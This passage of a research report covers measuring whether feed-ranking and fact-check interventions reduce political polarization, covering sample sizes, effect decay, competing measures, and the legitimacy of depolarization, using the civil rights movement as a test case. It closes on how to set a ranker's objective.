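The number of groups therefore determines whether the minority has almost no influence or something close to a veto. Neither result is obviously better, since the 40 might be defending a basic right or blocking a reasonable policy that nearly everyone else supports. The formula cannot distinguish between these cases, so people who run a consultation need to make this choice deliberately.

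### Effects on polarization

No published evaluation of a deployed bridging system appears to have measured polarization itself. Studies of Community Notes have measured sharing, belief in particular claims, accuracy, trust and perceived helpfulness. None of these outcomes shows whether people feel warmer toward the opposing party or move closer to it on policy.

Notes could plausibly bring the parties' factual beliefs closer together. If 40% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats believed a false claim, and a note cut both figures by a quarter, the gap would fall from 20 points to 15. But experiments have found that people often accept a factual correction without changing their opinion of the related policy.

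The effect on feelings is harder to predict. Fewer people would see an inflammatory falsehood if notes discouraged others from sharing it. But the Oversight Board cites research showing that American contributors tend to write notes on the other party's posts. Someone who mostly sees corrections under the other party's posts might conclude that its supporters are liars, even if every note is accurate and won approval from both sides.

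The Twitter experiment in which only some users saw notes could have tested this, but Wojcik and colleagues reported only its effect on likes and retweets. Their surveys asked people about the claims and the notes, but not how they felt about the other party.

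## How to measure whether an intervention worked

An evaluator testing whether a feed or a fact-checking note reduces polarization has to decide what to ask, when to ask it and how many people to ask. Most experiments on polarization have measured warmth toward the other party within minutes of the treatment. So many treatments increase warmth on this measure that an increase is weak evidence of a useful effect.

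### Size and persistence

For *Why Depolarization is Hard*, Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The treatments included corrections of misperceptions, conversations with opponents and calls for civility from party leaders. On average they reduced hostility by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. Rovine, in *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, reports that three quarters of the gain disappeared within a week and nearly all of it within two. If the effect fades at a constant rate, it halves every three and a half days:

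after one week: 5.4 × 0.25 = 1.35 points

after two weeks: 5.4 × 0.25² = 0.34 points

An evaluator who surveyed people immediately would therefore report an effect 16 times as large as one who waited two weeks.

The three researchers also tested two ways of strengthening the effect. In an experiment with 3,500 people, they gave some participants several treatments in one sitting. In another, with more than 5,000, they repeated a treatment later as a booster. Neither approach made the reduction in hostility substantially larger or longer-lasting. In another experiment, however, three short treatments spread over a week reduced animosity for at least a month. Given these mixed results, a designer can't assume that the effects of a feed will add up just because people see it every day.

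Santoro and Broockman expect the effects of contact between groups to fade because people return to their usual social surroundings, and they point out that few experiments on such contact have measured long-term effects. Some brief conversations with trained canvassers have changed attitudes for at least three months, but the canvassers used techniques meant to make the change last.

### Dislike, undemocratic attitudes and violence

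A treatment can reduce partisan dislike without reducing the political dangers that people associate with that dislike. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared the treatments on the same outcomes in a sample of 32,059 American partisans. The researchers invited scholars and activists to propose treatments and chose the 25 from 252 submissions.

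Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced animosity toward the other party. Only six reduced support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, and only five reduced support for violence against opponents. The table gives changes on scales from 0 to 100 for five of the treatments:

| Treatment | Animosity | Support for undemocratic practices | Support for partisan violence |
|---|---|---|---|
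| Video of political opponents bonding | −10.47 | No substantial change | No substantial change |
| Article describing an "exhausted majority" in both parties | −10.22 | Increased | No clear change |
| Survey data showing that few opponents support undemocratic acts | Reduced | −5.76 | −1.62 |
| Video of partisans learning that the other side is less extreme than they thought | Reduced | −2.24 | −2.79 |
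| Video about countries where democracy collapsed | Reduced | −4.74 | +2.29 |

Someone who measured only animosity would choose one of the first two treatments. The second made people more accepting of undemocratic practices, as did three of the other 24. The video about collapsing democracies increased support for violence mainly among the most conservative Republicans. It included footage of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which many Republicans regard as a legitimate protest.

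Voelkel and colleagues also checked whether the treatments that worked best on one outcome worked best on others. Across the 25 treatments, the effect on animosity had a correlation of 0.25 with the effect on undemocratic practices and −0.02 with the effect on violence. Academics who work on polarization had predicted 0.46 for both.

These correlations are imprecise because there are only 25 points. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.59 for undemocratic practices, so the academics may have been right about those. For violence it runs from −0.41 to 0.38, which excludes their prediction. Animosity correlated more strongly with distrust of people in general (0.73), reluctance to associate with opponents (0.71) and willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates of one's own party (0.56). Even so, only the four treatments that reduced animosity most also significantly reduced support for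 such candidates.

About two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues followed up on ten treatments that had reduced animosity, including the seven strongest. Six still had a significant effect, and on average 32% of the original reduction remained. They also rechecked ten effects on undemocratic practices and violence, and only one was still significant.

### Does dislike weaken democratic norms?

*Does affective polarization contribute to democratic backsliding in America?* reports that some researchers expect hostility between parties to have dire consequences for democracy, while others doubt that the two are linked.

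Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, tested the effects of affective polarization by changing how people felt about the other party and measuring what followed. In four of their five experiments, participants played three rounds of a game with a partner who supposedly belonged to the other party. The researchers randomly assigned whether the partner entrusted the participant with a large share of some money or sent nothing. In the fifth, they corrected participants' misperceptions about the other party and asked them to think about a friend who belonged to it.

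Participants with a trusting partner felt much warmer toward the other party and more comfortable mixing with its members. But they did not become more supportive of democratic norms or cooperation between the parties, and they judged their own representatives in Congress no differently. Broockman and colleagues argue that when people make real political choices, they can consider things such as the economy or a candidate's positions, which are more relevant than their general feelings. An abstract survey question leaves these out, so feelings may influence the answer more than they would influence a vote.

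In 2021, Jon Kingzette, James Druckman and colleagues argued that most people accept democratic principles in the abstract but often don't apply them to opponents they hate. Surveys do find that people who dislike their opponents more tend to support democratic norms less. But Vanagt, in *From Partisan Hearts to Cynical Minds*, proposes that hostility results from other factors that also affect support for democracy, in which case reducing the hostility alone would not increase that support.

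Most of the best experimental evidence that polarization weakens democratic norms comes from outside the United States. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment by Eelco Harteveld, Lars Erik Berntzen and colleagues in nine democracies. They told a third of the participants that supporters of opposing parties have a lot in common, and asked them to list at least three similarities. Those who did became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic principles. Berntzen concludes that polarization weakens democratic norms.

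The results varied considerably by country. Warmth did not clearly rise in France, Spain or Brazil. In Italy it rose, but some attitudes toward democracy got worse. In the United States, the rise in warmth was not statistically significant, so the lack of further effects there is weak evidence about what a larger rise would do. Listing similarities may also have made people more tolerant directly, rather than by making them feel warmer.

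Another possibility is that norms take longer to change than feelings. *Third Time's the Charm?* (2026), a conference paper, examines this with three attempts to change hostility over several weeks. For now, an evaluator who cares about democratic norms should measure them directly, because warmth toward the other party is not a reliable enough indicator of them.

### How each measure can mislead

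| Measure | How it can improve without the wanted change |
|---|---|
| Feeling thermometer | People give the answer they think the researchers want, or have an unusually likable opponent in mind |
| Social distance, such as comfort with a friend from the other party | People say they are tolerant but go on avoiding opponents |
| Trust game | People become more generous to everyone, or expect a better return from opponents |
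| Perceptions of the other side | People come to believe something that is too flattering |
| Behavior on a platform | The most hostile users leave or take their insults elsewhere |

The choice between the first two measures can considerably change the size of a result. In de Jong's experiment, the conversation raised British voters' sympathy for the other party's supporters by 1.19 points, but it raised their comfort with having friends among them by only 0.50 points on a scale of the same length. This is presumably because liking a group a little more is easier than accepting its members as friends.

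Combining questions into an index reduces the influence of any one of them, but indexes can overlap. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) describes the measures planned for the six-month feed trial. The polarization and social trust indexes both include a question about comfort with having friends in the other party. If both indexes improved, part of the improvement would be counted twice.

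Games played for money make insincere answers costly, but players can have several motives. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* (Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) used a trust game in which one player receives $2.50 and can keep it or send it to a second player. If the first player sends it, the second either takes $3.75 and returns $3.75, or takes $11 and returns nothing. Someone who takes the $11 may dislike the other player or simply want the money.

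To separate these motives, the researchers devised the nastiness game, in which the second player gets $2.50 whatever happens and decides only whether the first player gets $3.75 or nothing. Only 8.1% of participants left a supporter of their own party with nothing, but 34.0% did this to a supporter of the other party. Many of them thought it was the right thing to do. An intervention could raise thermometer ratings without changing that belief.

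In a third experiment, Fetchenhauer and colleagues showed half of about 1,000 participants the video of opponents bonding that had reduced animosity most in the megastudy. Liking for the other party's supporters rose slightly, from 2.92 to 3.11 on a seven-point scale. Trust in them did not clearly change. The share of people who left an opponent with nothing fell from 28.5% to 21.9%, but the share who did this *only* to opponents did not fall significantly (p = 0.075). The video may therefore have made some people kinder to everyone, although the result is also compatible with a modest reduction in discrimination against opponents.

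Feelings and behavior matched better in the megastudy, where participants divided 50 cents with a supporter of the other party. Untreated participants gave 17.6 cents, and the average treatment raised this by 2.2 cents. Treatments that improved thermometer ratings more also tended to increase gifts more, with a correlation of 0.83. But giving a stranger a few more cents moments after watching a video is weak evidence that someone will treat opponents fairly at work.

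An evaluator should score how accurate people's beliefs about the other side are, as well as how favorable. Suppose 30% of a party's supporters approve of some undemocratic practice, and their opponents' average estimate of that share falls from 40% to 10%. The opponents now see much less of a threat, but their error has grown from 10 points to 20.

Behavior on a platform is easy to record, but the group of users being measured can change. If nine users' posts have an average toxicity score of 0.1 and a tenth user's posts average 0.9, the average across users is 0.18. When the tenth user leaves, the average falls to 0.1, although nobody has become more civil. The plan for the six-month feed trial includes a useful check for this, the share of each platform's users who are still active in the fifth month.

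### How many people a trial needs

Small effects require very large samples. For a trial that compares two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.842 gives the trial 80% *power*, meaning it would detect a real effect of size d four times out of five. For the 0.027 SD reduction in the six-month feed trial, the formula gives about 21,500 people per group.

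A survey before the treatment reduces this number, because much of the variation in people's final answers reflects differences that already existed. If the two surveys have a correlation of r, the researchers can multiply the sample size by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is 0.36:

| Effect to detect | People per group without an earlier survey | People per group with one (r = 0.8) |
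|---|---|---|
| 0.43 SD | 85 | 31 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.027 SD | 21,500 | 7,750 |
| 0.0027 SD | 2,150,000 | 775,000 |

These figures count people who complete the final survey. In the six-month trial, about 40% of participants did, although the organizers had hoped that as many as 12,000 would. At the same rate, a trial that needed 7,750 people in each of two groups would have to start with nearly 39,000.

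Stray and colleagues improved their precision by pooling five rankers and using more than one survey, but their trial was still too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. Given the trial's p-value of about 0.02, an identical trial would reach significance slightly less than two-thirds of the time if the true effect is exactly 0.027 SD. A failed replication would therefore be weak evidence that the effect is not real.

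It is harder still to check whether a ranker works equally well for both parties. To detect a difference of 0.027 SD between its effects on Democrats and Republicans, researchers would need about four times as many people, or 31,000 per group even with the earlier survey. This is because each party supplies only half the sample and the chance errors in the two estimates add up. A trial can easily show that a ranker reduces polarization on average without showing that it does so in both parties.

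These numbers make it very difficult to optimize a feed continuously for survey results. Suppose a change to the ranker makes its effect 10% larger, from 0.027 to 0.0297 SD. Detecting this improvement would take 775,000 completed surveys per group. A platform can get that many clicks in minutes, but surveys are slow, many people ignore them, and the evaluator has to wait weeks to find out whether the effect lasts.

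Testing many versions at once also tends to exaggerate the effect of the one that looks best. Suppose a platform compares 20 new rankers with its existing one, using 7,750 people per group, and all 20 have the same true effect of 0.027 SD. By chance, the best-looking ranker would appear to have an effect of about 0.040 SD. After collecting more than 160,000 surveys, the platform would adopt a ranker that was no better than the other 19. A new trial of the winner would give an unbiased estimate of its effect, and the platform should publish that estimate instead of the original one.

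In practice, an automated system would have to optimize a proxy that is easier to collect than full surveys, such as a classifier's scores or answers to short questions inside the feed. The platform would use full surveys as an occasional check. The browser extension in the six-month trial inserted some survey questions into people's feeds. Such questions provide answers more often than full surveys, but only from people still using the feed.

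### Converting effects into years

Researchers often compare an effect to the number of years it took polarization to rise by the same amount. Voelkel and colleagues report that Americans' animosity toward the other party rose by 21.9 points between 1978 and 2016, or roughly 0.6 points a year, so they equate the megastudy's average effect of 5.0 points with about eight years of the increase. At the same rate, the two-degree gain in warmth from demoting hostile posts on X would equal about three and a half years.

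The number of years depends heavily on the period chosen. Rovine cites a 7% increase in animosity between 2016 and 2020 alone. If this means seven points on the thermometer, animosity was rising by 1.75 points a year. The 5.4-point average from the meta-analysis could then equal nine years or three:

5.4 / 0.6 = 9

5.4 / 1.75 = 3.1

Gap scores also complicate measurement, because the gap between people's ratings of the two parties grew at a different rate from their hostility toward the other party.

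Comparing a treatment's effect to years of rising polarization would be misleading even if everyone agreed on the rate of increase. The historical increase has lasted for decades, while the average treatment loses half its effect within days. Many other things changed over the same period, including the parties and the news media, and a short video reverses none of them. Broockman and colleagues moved people's feelings by the equivalent of three decades of change, but support for democratic norms stayed the same.

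A fairer comparison takes duration into account. If a 5.4-point gain in warmth halves every three and a half days, it adds up to about 27 point-days over time. A feed that kept people just 0.7 points warmer would reach the same total in 39 days and keep adding to it. By this measure, a permanent change in ranking with a small effect could achieve more than a single treatment with a much larger one. This assumes that the feed's effect stays constant while people use it, which researchers would have to test in a trial.

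### Randomizing whole communities

The plan for the six-month trial assigned each person to a feed separately. This is the most efficient way to measure how a feed affects the person who sees it, but it can miss effects that spread between people. If users with the new feed post less hostile material, their friends in the control group benefit too, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

Researchers could measure this by also varying how many people in each community get the new feed. Here is an invented example, with the average thermometer gap in three sets of communities:

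| Share of users with the new feed | Gap among users with the ordinary feed | Gap among users with the new feed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | – |
| Half | 39.4 | 38.0 |
| All | – | 37.0 |

A trial within the half-and-half communities would measure an effect of 1.4 points, less than half the full effect of changing everyone's feed, which is 3.0 points. People who keep the ordinary feed also gain 0.6 points when half of those around them switch.

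This design needs a much larger sample, because people in the same community resemble each other and are exposed to the same local events. If researchers survey m people in each community, they have to multiply the total sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between communities. Suppose ρ is only 0.01 and the researchers survey 1,000 people in each community. The multiplier is then about 11, so the 7,750 people per group become about 85,000, in 85 communities. Surveying more people in each community would barely help. Even with unlimited surveys, the researchers would need about 78 communities per group.

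Few platforms could divide their users into that many separate communities. There are many towns, but people in one town follow people in others, so the effects of the new feed would reach the control group. Countries and language communities are better separated, but there are too few of them to detect a small effect, and an election in one could easily outweigh the effect of the feed.

The size of a community also affects whether authors adapt. A politician with a national audience has little reason to write differently when the ranking changes in only a few towns. A trial in small communities could therefore measure how effects spread among friends but would miss much of the change in what prominent people post. To measure that change, a platform would have to switch whole countries or language communities to the new ranking, ideally one after another in random order, so that researchers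 could also compare authors' posts before and after each switch.

### A measurement scheme

A platform that wanted credible evidence about a new ranker could proceed as follows:

1. Before the trial, its researchers publicly register one main outcome and a few others. The main outcome could be warmth toward the other party, reported separately from warmth toward one's own. The others could include support for undemocratic practices and violence, the accuracy of beliefs about the other side, and behavior toward an opponent when money is at stake.
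2. They also register the largest harm they would accept, for example a fall of 0.05 SD in knowledge of the news. The ranker passes only if the confidence interval rules out a larger harm, since a harm that is not statistically significant may just be one that the trial was too small to detect.
3. They survey people before the change and again after several months with the new feed.
4. They then return a random half of the treated users to the ordinary feed and survey everyone a month later. If the effect persists only among those who kept the new feed, the ranking maintains it. If it also persists among those who went back, people have changed in a more lasting way.
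5. If the results are good, they repeat the trial with new users and then test the ranker in whole communities.

Researchers who test five outcomes instead of one, and apply a simple correction for multiple comparisons, need about 50% more participants to detect the same effect on each. This favors a short list of outcomes, but the megastudy gives a strong reason to measure more than animosity. The registration also needs a public record of changes, because readers can judge an update only if they can compare the two versions. The feed trial's organizers registered their plan on August 29, 2024, and last updated it on October 22, when some of the rankers were already running.

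People outside the company that runs the platform should be able to check the result, because the company benefits from a favorable one and controls the data on who saw which posts. An outside team could make the random assignments, run the surveys and receive records of what each consenting participant saw, with the right to publish whatever it found. Academics had much of this freedom in the 2020 experiments with Meta, but they depended on the company's cooperation. Researchers can avoid that dependence by using browser extensions, but these miss what people see on their phones.

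## Whether reducing polarization is a legitimate aim

Even if a platform showed in careful trials that its ranker reduces hostility between political camps, people could still object that it has no right to try. Hostility is sometimes a response to real wrongs, and democracies need disagreement. Finkel, Bail and colleagues (2021), in *Political Sectarianism*, recall that in 1950 the American Political Science Association worried that the United States was not polarized enough. They agree that voters benefit when parties offer clearly different programs, but they are concerned about hostility that has little to do with policy.

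### The case for reducing hostility

Finkel and colleagues argue that dislike of opponents becomes dangerous when people also see them as alien and immoral. They say this combination, which they call *political sectarianism*, makes losing an election feel like a threat to one's existence. Suppose a voter learns that her party's candidate wants to close polling stations in areas that support the opposition. Voting for him may still seem reasonable to her if she thinks he would harm democracy a little but his opponent would be a catastrophe. If millions of people reason this way, politicians learn that they can break the rules.

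Hostility can also weaken representation, because politicians have little reason to serve people who will never vote for them. In contested districts, the correlation between Democrats' shares of the House and presidential votes rose from 0.54 in the 1970s to 0.94 by the 2010s.

Some of the hostility rests on mistaken beliefs about who belongs to the other party. Republicans estimated that 44% of Democrats belonged to a labor union, but only 11% did. Democrats estimated that 44% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, but only 2% did. Correcting such errors is probably the easiest kind of depolarization to defend, because it doesn't require deciding how much people ought to like each other.

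Evidence from other countries suggests that the danger is serious. In *Toward a Theory of Pernicious Polarization and How It Harms Democracies*, McCoy and Somer (2019) compare eleven cases of what they call pernicious polarization, in which a single division between "us" and "them" outweighs all others. They found that it arose when politicians mobilized voters with demonizing language and their opponents either responded in kind or found no effective alternative. They found no particular social division or set of institutions behind it.

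In *What Happens When Democracies Become Perniciously Polarized?*, McCoy and Press (2022) identified 52 episodes of pernicious polarization since 1950. In 26 of them the country's democratic rating fell, and 23 of those countries ended up under some form of authoritarian rule. Polarization dropped below the pernicious level in 16 episodes, but later returned to that level in seven of those.

McCoy and Press do not claim that polarization caused the declines. Both ratings come from the same dataset, in which experts judge how polarized each country is, and experts who see a democracy failing may be more inclined to rate it as polarized. Interpreting the 50% figure also requires knowing how often less polarized democracies decline. Experiments in the United States have reduced dislike without strengthening support for democratic norms. The case for intervening is therefore stronger for hostility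 that leads people to excuse rule-breaking or violence than for dislike in general.

### The case against

Kreiss and McGregor (2023) argue in *A review and provocation* that researchers can treat polarization as a central threat to democracy only if they ignore inequality. When a group with less power demands equal treatment, people who benefit from the existing arrangement often resist, and the two sides grow further apart. A system that tried only to bring them together would treat the demand as part of the problem. If it succeeded, the inequality would remain, with less pressure to end it.

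Kreiss and McGregor's main example is the Black Lives Matter movement. They cite survey research by Jardina and Ollerenshaw, who found that white Democrats and white Republicans have perhaps never been so far apart on race. The gap grew largely because white Democrats became more sympathetic to Black Americans. This change registers as worse on a measure of issue polarization, but Kreiss and McGregor welcome it.

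Kreiss and McGregor also criticize the feeling thermometer for leaving out what the parties stand for. A voter whose rating of a party falls from 40 to 10 because its leaders tried to overturn an election gets the same score as one whose rating falls just as far because of a false rumor. They would prefer that researchers study extremism and judge it by whether a group accepts elections, equal rights and the rule of law.

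Their argument shows that polarization can accompany progress, but not that progress requires people to hate each other. They accept that polarization does harm when groups stop seeing each other as legitimate or stop trusting each other to hold fair elections. McCoy and Somer also think polarization can help democratize a country, but they describe how a justified challenge can go wrong. Challengers who represent excluded groups often provoke a backlash from established elites, and the challengers may respond by changing the rules to entrench their own power.

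The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to consensus as a goal. Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism* explains Mouffe's distinction between an enemy, whom people want to destroy, and an adversary, whose ideas they fight but whose right to defend those ideas they accept. Mouffe calls conflict between adversaries *agonistic*. In *Politics and Passions*, Mouffe (2002) complains that people who believe in an all-inclusive political center dismiss those who disagree as archaic or condemn them as evil. She argues that people stop debating real alternatives when they frame politics as right against wrong instead of right against left.

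A designer who agreed with Mouffe would want people to stop treating opponents as enemies, which is close to reducing affective polarization. But they would be wary of ranking posts by diverse approval, because a party's clearest statement of what it wants is often what the other party most dislikes.

Many people would also object to a company or a state trying to manage how citizens feel about each other. Contempt for a party can be a considered judgment, and voters use it to punish politicians. A government that reduces hostility between political camps may also reduce hostility toward itself, as pro-government news eventually did in the Turkish experiment. Vague terms make such efforts harder to challenge. Crooked Timber's *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* (2024) reports a critic's complaint that "toxicity" has no agreed definition and that people sometimes use the word to avoid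 hard debates about democracy.

### The civil rights movement as a test

Most Americans now admire the civil rights movement of the 1960s, but many did not at the time. In 1961, activists called Freedom Riders traveled through the South to test a federal ban on segregated buses, and mobs attacked them. Feministing's *Chart of the Day* (2016) cites a 1961 Gallup poll in which 61% of Americans disapproved of the riders' actions. People's Pundit Daily (2020) reports that 57% thought sit-ins, "freedom buses" and other demonstrations hurt the chances of integration in the South, while 27% thought they helped. In June 1963, 60% expected mass demonstrations to harm the cause of racial equality, according to Gallup's *Protests Seen Harming Civil Rights Movement*.

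Two months later, shortly before the March on Washington, 71% of Americans had heard of the plan for it. Poll records in the Civil Rights Movement Archive show that 23% of them viewed it favorably and 60% unfavorably. Salon (2016) points out that the movement was consistently nonviolent in the early 1960s, so violence by protesters cannot explain its unpopularity. But Pew Research Center's *50 years ago* (2015) recounts that in 1965 Americans clearly sided with the demonstrators in Selma, Alabama, against the state.

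These polls asked about protests rather than feelings toward political opponents, so they cannot show whether the movement increased affective polarization. A thermometer gap between Democrats and Republicans would also have been a poor guide. Kreiss and McGregor note that both parties generally upheld white authoritarian rule in the South, so the parties could get along while Southern states denied Black citizens their rights. Finkel and colleagues acknowledge that many periods of goodwill between the parties depended on excluding women and racial minorities.

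Suppose a social media platform in 1963 had applied the rankers from recent trials to posts about segregation. *Diverse Approval* scores a post by the lower of the two sides' predicted ratings. An announcement of the March on Washington might have scored 5 among supporters of integration and 1 among opponents, so it would have failed. A post urging both sides to be patient might have scored 3 with each and qualified. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* penalizes moral outrage, so it could have ranked a calm defense of segregation above an angry account of a beating at a lunch counter.

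The rule that Piccardi and colleagues tested, which demotes only posts with at least four hostile or antidemocratic features, would probably have done better. If the platform had rewritten the rule for race instead of party, it would have demoted a post that expressed hatred of Black activists, called for violence against them, rejected any compromise and defended keeping them from voting, but not the announcement of the march. The civil rights case is therefore a strong objection to rewarding broad approval or a calm tone on contested questions, but a much weaker objection to demoting calls for violence or for denying people their rights.

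### Constructive and destructive conflict

Depolarization researchers generally accept that conflict can be good. In *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, Stray (2021) takes from peacebuilding the goal of *conflict transformation*, which means making conflict more constructive instead of suppressing it. Stray and colleagues defend the six-month feed trial in the same terms, and Ovadya and Thorburn adopt the same goal for bridging systems.

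Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri (2023), in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, define constructive conflict as disagreement about issues between people who still recognize each other's dignity. They draw on the psychologist Morton Deutsch to describe destructive conflict, which continues after people have forgotten what started it. Each side turns from persuasion to threats and deception, and militants replace its more conciliatory leaders.

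A platform can look for these signs without deciding who is right about taxes or policing. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri do not want platforms to judge movements by their goals, since every mass movement claims to be fighting for justice. They also do not want platforms to suppress all conflict, which they call "authoritarian pacification".

They also point out that platforms already influence conflict. In 2018 the head of the media company BuzzFeed told Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive content was spreading furthest, which gave the company a reason to produce more. Facebook later stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. Angry reactions to those posts fell by more than half, while visits to the platform fell by only 0.18%. Such a change removes a pressure toward hostility that the platform's own ranker created. This is easier to justify than adding a pressure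 toward friendliness, because the platform does not have to decide how warmly citizens should feel about each other.

It is still hard to classify individual posts. Here are three invented posts about a bill that would tighten the rules for voting:

- "This bill will stop thousands of people from voting, and its sponsors should lose their seats."
- "Anyone who supports this bill is a racist."
- "People who support this bill should lose the right to vote."

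Most people would probably call the post about losing seats constructive and the one about losing the vote destructive. The accusation of racism is harder to classify. Kreiss and McGregor think that people who defend racial hierarchy deserve moral condemnation and distrust, so they might consider the post justified. Someone who supports the bill because they worry about fraud would find it false and insulting. Whether a ranker demotes the post or leaves it alone, one side will think the ranker has favored the other.

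A platform could avoid many of these disputes by demoting only calls for violence or for denying people equal rights. Even this rule is not neutral, because it favors people who accept democracy over people who do not. Mouffe draws the same boundary, arguing that people who reject the basis of pluralist democracy cannot take part in agonistic conflict and still count as enemies. A platform can openly defend its commitment to democratic rules, but it should not claim to be neutral.

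The narrow rule would also miss some dangerous speech. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri note that expressions of fear often precede violence and can be more common than hate speech. But people need to warn each other about real threats, and a platform that demoted posts expressing fear would hide some of those warnings.

### When one side breaks the rules more often

Even if a platform applies one rule to everyone, supporters of one party may break it more often. Researchers disagree about how much the American parties differ. Finkel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 51 experiments in which liberals and conservatives were about equally biased toward information that favored their own side. Other researchers think Republicans are more biased, partly because their beliefs are further from the scientific consensus on subjects like climate change. Finkel and colleagues call these conclusions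 tentative, but consider it well established that Republican politicians have moved further right than Democratic ones have moved left.

Counting how many posts a ranker demotes from each party is a poor test of fairness. In this invented example, supporters of each party write 1,000 posts:

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts | 100 | 50 |
| Hostile posts demoted (90% of them) | 90 | 45 |
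| Acceptable posts demoted by mistake | 18 (2%) | 57 (6%) |
| Total demoted | 108 | 102 |

The totals are nearly equal, but the ranker wrongly demotes Party B's acceptable posts three times as often as Party A's. If its error rate were 2% for both parties, Party B's total would fall to 64, and the ranker would look biased against Party A even though it treated both parties alike. To equalize the totals, a platform would have to overlook some of Party A's hostile posts or demote more of Party B's acceptable ones. An even-handed platform should therefore accept unequal totals and publish its error rates for each party.

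The platform needs people to judge which posts are hostile, and their politics can affect their judgment. Finkel and colleagues describe an experiment in which liberals and conservatives watched the same film of protesters clashing with police. Liberals rated the protesters as more violent when they believed the protest was against abortion than when they believed it was for gay rights, and conservatives did the opposite. The platform should therefore recruit judges from both groups. It can also swap the party names in a post and check whether the ranker's score changes. This check has limits because an accusation may be true of one party and false of the other.

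Critics on both sides are likely to see bias anyway. On the left, Kreiss and McGregor object to treating a movement for equality like a movement to protect an unequal order. They say much of the research would equate Black Lives Matter with Stop the Steal, the campaign to overturn the 2020 presidential election. They also warn that platforms could harm movements for equality by restricting emotional content, since these movements often rely on moral appeals.

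Many people on the right already distrust whoever applies the rules. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, about 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers tend to favor one side. Conservatives would have a reasonable complaint if a platform adopted Kreiss and McGregor's political judgments. For example, Kreiss and McGregor interpret a crude pro-Trump slogan about other people's feelings as expressing an interest in keeping white people on top. Many people who display the slogan would surely deny that. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri expect people to interpret any difference in enforcement as bias, even when one group breaks the rules more often.

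False content presents the same problem. If one party's supporters share more false claims, a uniform standard of accuracy will affect those supporters more. A platform could instead require supporters of both parties to approve each correction, as Community Notes roughly does, but the most divisive false claims would then often go uncorrected.

### Consent

Participants in the six-month feed trial gave informed consent, but the researchers did not tell them which ranking they had. This secrecy is justified in an experiment because people who know a ranker's purpose may answer the surveys differently. A platform that secretly reranked everyone's feed would not have that justification. Users would also have little chance to notice and object, since about three quarters of the participants in the ten-day experiment on X noticed no change.

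A platform should not keep a new ranker secret if it is designed to change people's political feelings, even if users never really agreed to engagement ranking either. That lack of agreement is a good argument for explaining the existing ranker as well.

An announced default that people can turn off is easier to defend, but the announcement should include the drawbacks. In the six-month trial, people with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences and appeared to cool toward their own party, and nobody would guess either effect from a label such as "healthier conversations". Most people probably never change a default, so keeping it is weak evidence that they agree with it. The platform could get clearer consent by asking everyone to choose between rankers, but fewer people would then use the depolarizing one.

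Users who can choose their own ranking can also use it to avoid their opponents. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues examined a ranking based on the posts people said they wanted. It reduced angry and hostile content but might also reinforce echo chambers. The people who choose a depolarizing ranking may also be those who need it least.

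Readers' consent does not cover the people whose posts a ranker demotes, such as a protest organizer who may lose much of her audience. She has little to complain about if a few readers choose such a ranker, because nobody owes her their attention. But a company that makes it the default for hundreds of millions of people largely decides which movements they hear from.

Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri think that society, rather than platforms, should decide how to distinguish constructive from destructive conflict. They propose public guidelines for platform design, similar to safety standards for buildings. A government could write such guidelines to protect itself from criticism, so the opposition would need a real say in them. But representing the main parties would not be enough, since a committee of Democrats and Republicans in 1963 could easily have left out the civil rights marchers.

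## What objective an AI system could be given

Even with good public guidelines, engineers would still have to give a ranker or chatbot an *objective*, a quantity it can compute and optimize. "Make conflict more constructive" is not such a quantity. Engineers could instead tell a system to shrink the thermometer gap, show less hostile content, favor posts that both sides like, correct false beliefs about opponents, reproduce the opinion changes of a deliberative poll, or give users what they would want on reflection. Some of these objectives reward the qualities of a post and others reward a change in a person, a difference that matters a great deal once a system optimizes hard.

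### How much bridging to reward

No platform is likely to give up engagement altogether, so a realistic ranker would add a second term to it:

score = engagement + λ × bridging

Engagement is the predicted chance that a user responds to a post, bridging is a classifier's score from 0 to 1, and λ (lambda) sets how much the bridging score counts. Here are three invented posts:

| Post | Engagement | Bridging | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
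|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile attack on the other party | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Constructive argument about a policy | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Bland appeal for unity | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

The hostile post ranks first when λ is 0, the constructive post when λ is 0.1, and the bland post when λ is 0.5. The constructive post ranks first only when λ is between 0.06 and 0.2, and that range depends on the posts. If the constructive post's engagement were 0.04 instead of 0.07, it would not rank first at any value of λ. The hostile post would rank first for λ up to 0.1, and the bland post for higher values.

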